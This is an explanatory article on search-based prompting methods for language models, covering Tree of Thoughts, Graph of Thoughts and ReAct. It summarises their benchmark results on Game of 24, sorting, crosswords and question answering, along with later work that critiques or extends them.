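For 10, 13 and 13, the evaluator might try 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and correctly conclude that the numbers are too big, as no combination of them makes 24. The "maybe" for 6, 9 and 13 is too cautious, because 6 × (13 − 9) = 24, but it does no harm because the search keeps the state. Yao and colleagues had the model rate each state three times to reduce the effect of a single bad rating.

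Both states on the second level contain 4 and 6. The program treats them as different because the thoughts that led to them came in a different order, so it does the same work twice.

### What GPT-4 gained from the search

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

| Method | Games solved |
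|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct prompt, then up to 10 revisions with oracle feedback | 27% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state | 45% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states | 74% |

About 60% of the chains failed at the first equation, within the first three words (such as "4 + 9"). Correct chains were too rare for voting to help much.

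The most informative comparison is with the best of 100 chains. A real system could pick out the correct chain in this game, because a one-line program can check whether an expression equals 24, although Yao and colleagues call this an oracle setup. The 100 chains used slightly more generated tokens than one tree search, but the search solved 25 more games, so it gained more than extra attempts alone would have given.

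To find out whether generating or evaluating matters more, Yao and colleagues swapped in the weaker GPT-3.5 for one role at a time.

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 generates | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 generates | 31% | 19% |

Using the weaker evaluator lowered the score by 10 points, and using the weaker generator lowered it by 43. An evaluator can only choose among the candidates it receives, so even perfect ratings don't help if no candidate leads to 24.

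Tree of Thoughts had little room to improve on tasks where a single chain already did well. In a generic version, GPT-4 voted first on five strategies and then on five solutions. It scored 90% on GSM8K and 83% on StrategyQA, compared with 86% and 82% for a single chain. Each test had only 100 questions, so the differences could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues also did not compare the method with self-consistency on these two datasets, which would have been a fairer test than comparing it with a single chain.

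The creative writing task asked for four paragraphs that end in four given, unrelated sentences. In a blind comparison, some of the co-authors preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found 38 pairs about equal. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 10, and its scores averaged 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts and 6.93 for chain of thought. But passages that the model wrote directly and then revised up to five times averaged 7.67 without a tree. Unlike a wrong first equation in Game of 24, which has to be discarded, a draft can be improved sentence by sentence.

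### When the evaluator discards a solvable state

If the evaluator overrates a dead end, the search wastes some effort and may drop a better state to make room for it. If the evaluator rates a solvable state "impossible", the search may lose the solution for good.

At each step of a crossword, the program works out which letters are already fixed in every unfilled clue and has GPT-4 judge whether any word could still fit. If GPT-4 judges even one clue "impossible", the program prunes that partial solution. Yao and colleagues tested the method on 20 puzzles, then tested it again with parts removed.

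| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| With the best board chosen by an oracle | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Pruning helped overall, because the search had only 100 steps and would otherwise have used many of them on hopeless boards. But the version without pruning found the correct board in four puzzles, although it output only one of them. The full method couldn't solve three of those four puzzles. GPT-4 had rejected correct words that it didn't recognise, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Asking the model three times doesn't fix this kind of error, because it will probably fail to recognise the word each time.

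In Game of 24, the evaluator may also reject a partial solution that can reach 24. For example, one solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), whose first step, 8 ÷ 3, leaves 3, 8 and about 2.667. An evaluator that makes a few quick attempts with these numbers could easily miss the solution. Keeping five states instead of one raised the success rate from 45% to 74%, which suggests that the top-rated state is often the wrong one to rely on.

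A search can allow for unreliable ratings by treating them as uncertain evidence. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only noisy signs of the true state. Here the hidden state is how useful a partial solution is, and the noisy sign is the model's rating. At every point the search can continue from the current thought, go back to the previous one or generate a new one. It spends more time where the ratings have been good, but no rating permanently rules out a branch.

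This search solved 89.4% of games from the same collection, with GPT-3.5 as the generator and GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. Yao and colleagues had solved 31% with a similar pairing. Newer model versions and a generous one-hour limit per game may explain part of the difference, though the search solved most games within ten minutes.

A reliable check on the final answer also makes a bad rating less harmful, because the search can continue after a wrong answer. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best on tasks that have such a check, like mathematics with numeric answers and programs with unit tests.

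### Game of 24 after 2023

Later search methods score so high on the game that it has little use left as a test. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a score of 81% with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts, and *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100%. The second method searches forward from the four numbers and also one step backward from 24, and a program checks whether the two searches meet. For example, 24 = 4 × 6, so the forward search only needs to reach 4 and 6.

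Reasoning models try alternatives within a single chain. *ReJump* (2025) includes a chain in which DeepSeek-R1 tries to make 24 from 2, 8, 10 and 10. The model tries 10 − 10, then gets 16 from 8 × 2 × 1 and 36 from 8 × 2 + 10 + 10, and rejects each attempt. It then finds the solution (2 + 10 ÷ 10) × 8. The model performs the same operations as in Tree of Thoughts, but without an outside program to keep track of them.

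*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three such models on an easier and a harder set of games:

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

The games differ from the 100 that Yao and colleagues used, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score can't be compared directly with that of the 2023 tree search. All three models came out in the first half of 2025, and their successors are much better at mathematics. Still, the scores show that training a model to reason had not by itself made this small search problem easy in 2025.

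### Should the model write the search program instead?

Game of 24 is small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results, counting both orders of subtraction and division. That makes 36 states after one step. Three numbers form three pairs, so each of those states leads to 18 more, and each state with two numbers leads to six. The total is

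1 + 36 + 36 × 18 + 36 × 18 × 6 = 4,573

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) argues that calling a language model at every step of such a search is wasteful and makes the search less reliable. A good search algorithm is sound, meaning it returns only valid solutions, and complete, meaning it finds a solution if there is one. Tree of Thoughts is neither, because the model may propose an illegal step and the limits on breadth may exclude the only solution. Adding a program that rejects illegal steps would make the search sound, but someone who can write that program can usually also write one that generates all the legal steps, which makes the language model unnecessary during the search.

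Katz and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write two short Python functions. One takes a list of numbers and returns every list that a single operation can produce from it. The other checks whether the list contains only the number 24. A person tested the code and reported errors back to the model. For Game of 24, the two functions together took an average of 2.2 exchanges. They repeated this five times and ran each version with a standard breadth-first search on all 1,362 games. Every version solved the 1,361 games that have a solution and correctly reported that the other has none. The slowest took 6.83 seconds for all the games, about as long as one call to GPT-4. They estimated that Tree of Thoughts would need about 102,000 calls and would still examine at most 1.6% of the states.

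The same approach solved all 502 tasks in a set from Blocksworld, in which the player stacks blocks in a required order. It also correctly answered all 4,000 questions in a set from PrOntoQA, which tests chains of logical rules.

The crossword result is much weaker. Katz and colleagues' program solved all 20 puzzles, but they gave it ten possible answers for every clue, always including the correct one, and it only had to fit them together. Much of the difficulty for a language model is thinking of the word, so the program had an easier problem than Tree of Thoughts did, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

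Other researchers have since addressed two limitations of the approach. A person has to check the code, and a search that tries everything soon becomes too slow as problems grow. Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person with unit tests, whose error messages go back to the model until the functions pass, and again reached 100% on their test sets. To speed up the search, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) has the model also write a function that estimates how promising a state is. The model writes this function once per type of problem, and the search can then call it millions of times without using the model again.

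The best defence of Tree of Thoughts is that many tasks have no states that a program can represent. For example, no function can list every sensible plan for a story or test whether the finished story is coherent. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the method as a middle ground between letting a model write a whole plan unaided and using it only to translate the problem for a conventional planner. Specialised software could already solve crosswords, but Yao and colleagues wanted to see how far a general model could get on them by guiding its own search.

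The objection does hold for Game of 24. The game is useful for studying how models search, but it isn't a reason to use Tree of Thoughts in practice. An agent that can run code should write a program to do the search whenever it can state the rules exactly.

### What changes when a language model guides the search

Sharon's paper describes Tree of Thoughts in the terms computer scientists use for search algorithms. A route planner illustrates the comparison.

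| Component | Route planner | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| State | A place on the map | The problem and the thoughts so far |
| Successor function | All roads from that place | A few next thoughts from the model |
| Cost so far, g | Distance travelled | Number of thoughts, zero, or the negative log of their probability |
| Heuristic, h | Straight-line distance to the destination | A rating of how promising the state looks |
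| Goal test | Whether the place is the destination | A check by a program, an environment or a model |

The standard algorithm A* always continues from the state with the lowest g + h. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is certain to find the lowest-cost solution. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road is shorter. A model's rating is an estimate of success and has no connection to the remaining distance. Setting h = −log(rating) turns a high rating into a low cost that a program can add to g, but h may still overestimate the remaining cost. Sharon found no implementation in the survey that calculated its heuristic from an explicit model of the task, so none was guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution.

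The successor function also differs. A route planner gets the same roads each time it returns to a junction, but a language model may propose different thoughts when the program returns to the same state. Revisiting a state can therefore be worthwhile. This is one reason to use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches repeatedly and keeps statistics on the results.

Tree of Thoughts could also use other standard search techniques, such as removing duplicates. In the worked example above, the search reached the numbers 4 and 6 by two routes and continued from both. Conventional search programs detect such duplicates and drop one. To do the same, Tree of Thoughts would need a way to tell from the text that two partial solutions have reached the same state, which is simple for a list of numbers and difficult for a half-finished argument.

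Sharon also found that researchers tended to choose different search algorithms for short and long problems. For short problems such as Game of 24, they compared many states before going deeper. For crosswords, block stacking and programming, which take more steps to solve, they followed one path to the end before comparing it with others. Sharon doesn't claim that either choice caused better results.

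### Searching by the model's own probabilities

Most versions of Tree of Thoughts call the model once to write a thought and again to rate it. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, drop the separate rating. Their search instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each thought as it writes them, which cost nothing extra. They adapted an existing algorithm called Levin Tree Search, which gives each state the cost

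cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

Here g(s) is the number of thoughts in the state and π(s) is the product of their probabilities. The search works as follows:

1. Put the starting state on a list.
2. Take the state with the lowest cost off the list.
3. If it is a finished solution, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, sample a few next thoughts (three in the experiments), remove duplicates and put the resulting states on the list.
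5. Go back to step 2 unless the budget of model queries has run out.

Suppose the model gives one first step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Their costs are 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the search continues from the first. If the model then gives two next steps a probability of 0.5 each, both new states have a cost of 2/(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7. The search switches to the other first step, which has a lower cost of 2.5. A depth-first search would have explored everything below the first choice before turning to the second.

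The formula also limits how long the search can take. The number of states it expands before it reaches a finished solution is at most

N ≤ min g(s) / π(s)

where the minimum is over all finished solutions in the sampled tree. If one of them has four thoughts and a total probability of 0.5, the search expands at most eight states. The proof is short. Let c be the lowest cost of any finished solution. Every state that the search expands before reaching it satisfies g(s) ≤ c × π(s). The number of expanded states is at most the sum of the depths at the ends of the branches, and the probabilities at those ends add up to at most one, so the number can't exceed c. But the bound applies to the first finished solution, which may be wrong.

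Pendurkar and Sharon tested the method on four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they set the query budget high enough for depth-first search to finish an attempt on every problem. Levin Tree Search was more accurate in 21 of 28 combinations of task and model, and equal in the other seven. These are some of the results:

| Task | Model | Levin Tree Search | Depth-first search |
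|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| PrOntoQA | Qwen 2, 7 billion | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting five numbers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Depth-first search sometimes did slightly better at intermediate budgets because it completes an attempt sooner. Beam search did about as well on the easiest block puzzles but worse on harder ones. In the sorting task, Levin and depth-first search both relied only on the model's probabilities, so they differed only in search order, and the gain was at most five points.

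The method depends on the model giving higher probabilities to better thoughts, which PaLM failed to do for whole chains in the self-consistency experiments. Game of 24 would be a hard case, since GPT-4's chains succeeded only 4% of the time in 2023. If a correct three-step solution has a probability of 0.04, the bound is 3/0.04 = 75 expansions. Wrong answers would usually have lower costs, so the search would probably return a wrong answer first unless a program checked each answer and let the search continue. Pendurkar and Sharon left the game out because more than 40% of the steps that their smallest model proposed in a preliminary test were invalid.

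## What does Graph of Thoughts gain by merging thoughts?

In Tree of Thoughts, every thought continues exactly one earlier thought. If one branch contains a good first half of an answer and another contains a good second half, no later thought can build on both, so the search has to choose one. This rules out the common method of splitting a large problem into parts, solving each part separately and combining the results.

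*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by letting a thought have several parents. It describes the model's reasoning as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of thoughts and E contains an edge from t₁ to t₂ if the model was prompted to use t₁ to produce t₂. Chains and trees are special cases of such a graph.

The method has five main operations:

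| Operation | What it does | Edges it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Produces k new thoughts from one thought v | From v to each new thought |
| Aggregate | Combines k thoughts into one new thought | From each of the k thoughts to the new one |
| Refine | Has the model improve a thought v | From v to itself |
| Score | Rates a thought, using a program, a model or a person | None |
| Keep the best | Passes on only the thoughts with the highest scores | None |

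Before the run starts, the user arranges these operations in a graph of operations, which specifies their order. A program then follows the graph and sends the prompts to the model. The program uses the scores to choose which attempts to keep, but it can't use them to add a step when a problem turns out to be harder than the user expected.

### Sorting 32 numbers

The main test task is to sort a list of digits from 0 to 9 with many repeats. Language models of the time could sort short lists, but in longer ones they lost count of the repeats. A program scores each attempt by its errors:

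error = X + Y

X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the wrong order. Y adds up the differences between how many times each of the ten digits appears in the input and in the output. For example, if the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the model returns 0, 3, 1, then X is 1 because 3 comes before 1, and Y is 1 because a 3 is missing, so the error is 1 + 1 = 2.

Besta and colleagues print a full run on 32 numbers:

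| Step | Attempts | Errors per attempt | Errors in the attempt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the list into two halves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the first half | 5 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Sort the second half | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Merge the sorted halves | 10 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Repair the merged list | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 |

The run ended with a correct list, but only because the program could recognise the few good attempts. All ten merges contained a mistake, and eight of the ten repairs made the list worse. The model explained the one successful repair incorrectly, writing that the list lacked three 1s, two 5s and six other numbers when only one 1 was missing.

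Like Game of 24, this task is useful only as a test, because a short program can do it exactly. In two of the other tasks, finding the numbers that two sets have in common and counting how often a text names each country, even the scores depend on knowing the answer, because Besta and colleagues define errors by comparison with the correct result. The harness uses these scores to choose between attempts, which amounts to oracle feedback unless a program computes the answer. In that case, the language model is unnecessary.

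In the fourth, more realistic task, the model merges several overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one and rates the result for how much information it keeps and how little it repeats.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also compare the methods by the shape of their graphs. The latency of a final thought is the number of steps needed to reach it. Its volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced it, meaning those from which a path of edges leads to it. For about N thoughts and a branching factor of k, they give:

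| Method | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | N | N |
| Self-consistency with k chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree of Thoughts | logₖ N | about logₖ N |
| Graph of Thoughts | logₖ N | N |

The last row describes a tree that branches out and then merges back symmetrically. Suppose it starts with one thought and doubles the number at each of three steps, giving levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8 thoughts, then merges them in pairs into levels of 4, 2 and 1. The last of these 22 thoughts is six steps from the first, and all 21 earlier thoughts can influence it. The last thought in a chain of 22 has the same volume but is 21 steps from the first. In a tree that only branches, just three earlier thoughts can influence each thought on the level of eight.

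Volume counts the earlier thoughts that could have influenced a given thought, even if their influence was slight. A merge prompt contains the two lists to combine but not the work behind them, so an early thought affects the merge only through what later thoughts preserve of it. The latency figures also count every thought as taking the same time to write, but the last merge in a sorting task takes longer because it has to write out the whole list.

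### How much better were the results?

Besta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the main experiments because of their budget, with 100 inputs for most tasks. They compared Graph of Thoughts with two versions of Tree of Thoughts, one that made many attempts per level and one that made fewer attempts over more levels. When sorting lists of 128 numbers, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than the first version and cost over 31% less. Besta and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a 62% increase in sorting quality.

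The advantage grew with the length of the list. Graph of Thoughts cost about the same as the second version of Tree of Thoughts, and its median error was only slightly lower for 32 numbers, but 61% lower for 64 and 69% lower for 128. A single chain of thought was much cheaper than either method, but Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 65% lower than the single chain's on 64 numbers.

An independent test found a smaller gain in quality and a larger saving. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran both methods with GPT-3.5 on 50 lists of 128 numbers:

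| | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per list | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| Cost per list | 15.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Time, one call after another | 452 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Time, calls in parallel where possible | 39 seconds | 30 seconds |

Graph of Thoughts made 31% fewer errors at 69% lower cost, but still left about 13 errors in a typical list. It was only slightly faster when calls ran in parallel, because Tree of Thoughts can also make its attempts on each level at the same time.

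In this experiment, Tree of Thoughts sorted the whole list 20 times without splitting it, kept the best attempt and tried to repair it over several rounds. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of splitting and merging, and much of the gain probably comes from giving the model lists of 16 numbers instead of 128. Merging allows the use of those short lists, but it also introduces errors. When Fricke and colleagues tuned the settings automatically without letting the cost rise, the best version averaged 12.1 errors. It made fewer attempts at sorting each part (2 instead of 5) and more at each merge (13 instead of 10).

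Splitting a task adds overhead because the harness repeats the instructions and worked examples for every part. In the country-counting task, Besta and colleagues found that this overhead became significant as they cut the text into more passages. They reduced it by shortening the examples to match the shorter passages.

The results for merging documents are less favourable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a review of how graphs can help language models, cite these figures from earlier experiments:

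| Method | Score out of 10 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6.524 | 3,153 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 7.559 | 27,685 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7.715 | 51,486 |

Here Graph of Thoughts uses fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts, but its quality is slightly lower. It uses almost nine times as many tokens as a chain of thought and scores about one point higher.

All four tasks are easy to divide, and Besta and colleagues say that the method is best suited to such tasks. Many problems are harder to divide. In Game of 24, for example, a player can't solve two of the numbers separately and then join the solutions, because the best operation for one pair depends on the other pair. Someone also has to know how to divide the task before the model starts. For sorting, that person must already know merge sort, which the prompts describe step by step.

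### Letting a model choose the operations

*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed graph of operations with a policy agent, a second role for the language model. The policy agent reads a description of the current graph and the operations so far, then chooses what to do next, and a reasoning agent carries it out. To make the choices more reliable, the harness runs the policy agent five times at each step and takes the most common answer.

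One example is a HumanEval problem that asks for the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string. The policy agent first chooses to split the problem, so the reasoning agent writes an outline that calls functions it hasn't written yet. It then writes each function, and the harness tests them. One function fails its tests, so the policy agent has the reasoning agent revise it using the results. These test results are observations from an environment, which the original sorting experiments didn't use.

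With the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in both roles, the results on HumanEval were:

| Method | Problems solved | Queries per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 77.4% | 1 |
| Three fixed graphs | 60.1% to 67.5% | 8.2 to 34.8 |
| ARIES | 89.0% | 5.3 |

Gimenes and colleagues emphasise the gain of up to 29 points over the fixed graphs, but the fixed graphs did worse than a single direct prompt. The gain over the direct prompt is 11.6 points, and some of it may come from the test results, which the direct prompt doesn't include. The figure of 5.3 queries almost certainly doesn't include all the votes, since choosing one operation already takes five.

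ARIES did badly on longer sorting tasks. The table gives the average errors per list with the same model:

| Numbers to sort | One direct prompt | Three fixed graphs | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 to 3.46 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 to 18.65 | 32.74 |

Gimenes and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the problem. Longer lists need more rounds of merging, and merging accounted for 86% of the policy agent's errors on 64 numbers and 68% on 128. Even for 32 numbers, only 60% of merges in the fixed graphs and 12% of attempts to repair a faulty list succeeded. Sorting a list split into eight parts takes seven merges. If each merge had a 60% chance of success and the harness tried it only once, all seven would succeed about 3% of the time (0.6⁷). Repeated attempts help if a program can pick out a correct one, but the run on 32 numbers shows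 that ten attempts can all fail.

Model size also limited ARIES. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama in both roles, it averaged 1.29 errors on 32 numbers, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the fixed graphs.

The last row of the table also weakens the case for the original method. For 128 numbers, the best fixed graph did no better than one direct prompt to this 2024 model, even though Gimenes and colleagues had used thousands of queries to tune the fixed graphs. The graphs still helped this stronger model with 64 numbers, but the gain no longer grew steadily with the length of the list.

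A small trained network can also choose the operations. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such networks for five tasks much like the original ones. At each step, a network adds a layer of operations, removes the last layer or stops. The networks solved about 94% of problems of the sizes used in training, and about 75% when the test included larger ones. But to save money, Riesen and von Niederhäusern never called a language model during training or evaluation. They simulated GPT-3.5 using the success rates they had measured for each operation. This shows that a network can learn when to split a problem, but only when it receives reliable scores and a person has already defined the useful operations.

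### Merging in agents

The original Graph of Thoughts takes no actions, so merging can only combine what the model and the input already contain. Agents have more to merge, because different attempts may turn up different facts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies agents that do long searches and write research reports. Its method runs the same agent several times independently and combines the trajectories into one answer. Voting doesn't work for research reports or other open-ended text.

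Some earlier systems give a model all the final answers and have it write a better one, which discards the evidence each attempt found. Others summarise each trajectory first, which keeps some of the evidence but loses details and takes an extra model call per attempt. These systems use the aggregate operation from Graph of Thoughts, but apply it only once, to finished attempts. They don't split the task into a planned graph, and the attempts don't share partial results while they run.

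In other work, the model writes the graph. In *On the Diagram of Thought*, Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2024) train one model to propose statements, criticise them and write a conclusion from those that survive. A simple program checks the format, for example that a step refers only to earlier steps, but doesn't direct the search. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) similarly has a model label its steps, and a step labelled "aggregate" should have several parents. In both cases the model generates the merges as it writes, so the user doesn't have to design a graph of operations for each task.

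Merging is simplest when the agents only read, because their searches don't interfere with one another and a model can combine what they found. But if two attempts have changed the same file in different ways, a merged description of their work doesn't produce a working file. An agent still has to make the combined change in the environment and test it.

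## How does ReAct combine reasoning with actions?

Two robot systems from Google came shortly before ReAct. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, which picks a kitchen robot's next skill by multiplying a language model's estimate of the probability that the skill is a useful next step by a separately trained estimate of the probability that the robot can carry it out in its current situation. The robot completed 74% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, but the language model received no report of whether a skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added such reports to the prompt as text after each step, along with the objects in view. In 120 trials, some of which a person deliberately disturbed, its robot succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for SayCan.

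ReAct adds thoughts that the model writes for itself. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible texts, Yao and colleagues let the agent choose from the larger set

Â = A ∪ L

A text âₜ that it picks from L is a thought, which only extends the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Because L, the set of possible thoughts, is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. ReAct therefore relies on a model that already writes sensible text, and gives it a few worked examples. To make each example, a person solves a task by hand and writes down their thoughts alongside their actions. The original method needs no further training.

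### A thought before every action, or only where needed

For questions that require looking things up, the examples have a thought before every action. Each search depends on what the last one returned, so the model usually has something to work out before searching again.

A household game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, and most of them, like opening the next cabinet, need no reasoning. So the examples in ReAct's prompt for this game include thoughts only to split the goal into parts, note that a part is done, choose the next part, or guess where an object is likely to be. The model then decides when to write a thought.

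Later work has tried to train this decision. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an agent chooses at every step whether to write a new plan pₜ (dₜ = 1) or continue with the old plan pₜ₋₁ (dₜ = 0). The same language model makes this choice, writes the plan and picks the action, and it learns through reinforcement learning when a new plan is worth the extra tokens.

### One question, step by step

In one of the hand-written examples for HotpotQA, the question is what the elevation range is for the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The table shows a paraphrase of this example.

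| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" on the page | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search for "High Plains" | The name refers to two different regions |
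| 4 | The one in the United States is the right one | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That answers the question | Submit "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The thoughts in steps 2 and 4 deal with observations that lacked the information the agent needed. Every fact in the answer comes from a page, so a reader can check each one.

Yao and colleagues also made an acting-only prompt by removing the thoughts from these examples, so an agent using it goes straight from each observation to the next action.

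### Results on questions and claims

The main experiments used the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters. Besides HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues used Fever, a set of claims that the model must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to judge from it. Self-consistency here means a vote over 21 chains of thought.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | Fever, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
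| Direct prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it fails | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if votes are split | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best trained systems at the time | 67.5% | 89.5% |

ReAct beat chain of thought on Fever, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail that the model doesn't remember. On HotpotQA it did slightly worse than both chain of thought and a direct prompt with no access to Wikipedia. Adding thoughts to actions raised the score by about two points on each dataset. That gain is small, because PaLM's ReAct score on HotpotQA differed by as much between two runs. It was 29.4% in a separate run on 500 randomly chosen questions, two points higher than in the main comparison.

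The search tool, which found articles only by name, was part of the problem. Yao and colleagues made it weaker than the best search systems of the time to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look for.

To see where each method went wrong, they read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each. These were the causes of failure:

| Cause | ReAct | Chain of thought |
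|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning errors, including repeated loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Correct answer that didn't match the stored one | 29% | 28% |

Chain of thought failed on about 71% of the questions, so if the sample is typical, invented facts led to wrong answers on about 40% of them. ReAct largely avoided inventing facts, but a common failure was repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this came from always picking the most likely token, which gives the model little chance to break out of a loop. Useless search results also tended to disrupt the reasoning that followed.

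The last row of the table shows that exact-match scoring understates the accuracy of both methods. If 28% or 29% of the answers marked wrong were actually correct, both methods answered about half the questions correctly. Chain of thought relied on invented facts or reasoning in 14% of its correct answers, compared with 6% for ReAct. Someone who has to rely on the answer may care more about this than about a two-point difference in accuracy.

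### When to trust memory and when to look things up

Chain of thought structured arguments better than ReAct but was less factually accurate, so Yao and colleagues combined them using two simple rules.

- **Look things up first.** Run ReAct. If it hasn't answered after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever, use self-consistency instead.
- **Use memory first.** Sample n chains of thought. If the most common answer gets fewer than n/2 votes, run ReAct instead.

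With 21 chains, the model keeps the top answer if it gets 11 votes but searches Wikipedia if it gets only 10. The step limits have little effect on accuracy, because fewer than 2% of ReAct's correct answers took as many as seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever.

The step limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, and a split vote suggests that the model's answer is unreliable. A deployed agent could use both rules, since neither requires oracle feedback. But they miss some errors. An agent that quickly submits a wrong answer never reaches the step limit, and a wrong answer can win the vote if enough chains make the same mistake.

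Both combinations beat ReAct alone and self-consistency alone. With only three to five chains, they matched self-consistency with 21. Looking things up first worked better on HotpotQA and using memory first worked better on Fever, so anyone applying the rules to a new task would have to test both orders.

### Training smaller models on ReAct trajectories

Smaller models could not learn ReAct from examples in the prompt. PaLM models with 8 or 62 billion parameters did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with direct, chain-of-thought or acting-only prompts.

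Yao and colleagues then trained these models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, and did the same with correct outputs from the other methods. After training, ReAct performed best of the four methods. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct trajectories outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the largest one.

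According to the ReAct paper, training on direct answers or chains of thought mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, while training on trajectories teaches it how to find facts, a skill that carries over to new questions. The experiment used the answer key to select the training data, but the trained agent doesn't need the key.

### Results in games and shopping

In ALFWorld and WebShop, an agent can't answer from memory, so the comparison is between acting with thoughts and acting without them. For each of the six types of chore in ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote three example games and made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair. The table gives the share of the 134 test games that each method completed.

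| Method | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only | Not reported | 45% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| ReAct with thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue | 48% | 53% |

Even the worst ReAct prompt completed 48% of the games, more than the best acting-only prompt. Adding thoughts raised the completion rate for all six prompts, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. But the six ReAct prompts differed only in which two examples they contained and in what order, and their completion rates ranged from 48% to 71%. That 23-point spread is close to the 26-point gap between the best ReAct prompt and the best acting-only prompt, so the choice and order of examples mattered almost as much as the thoughts.

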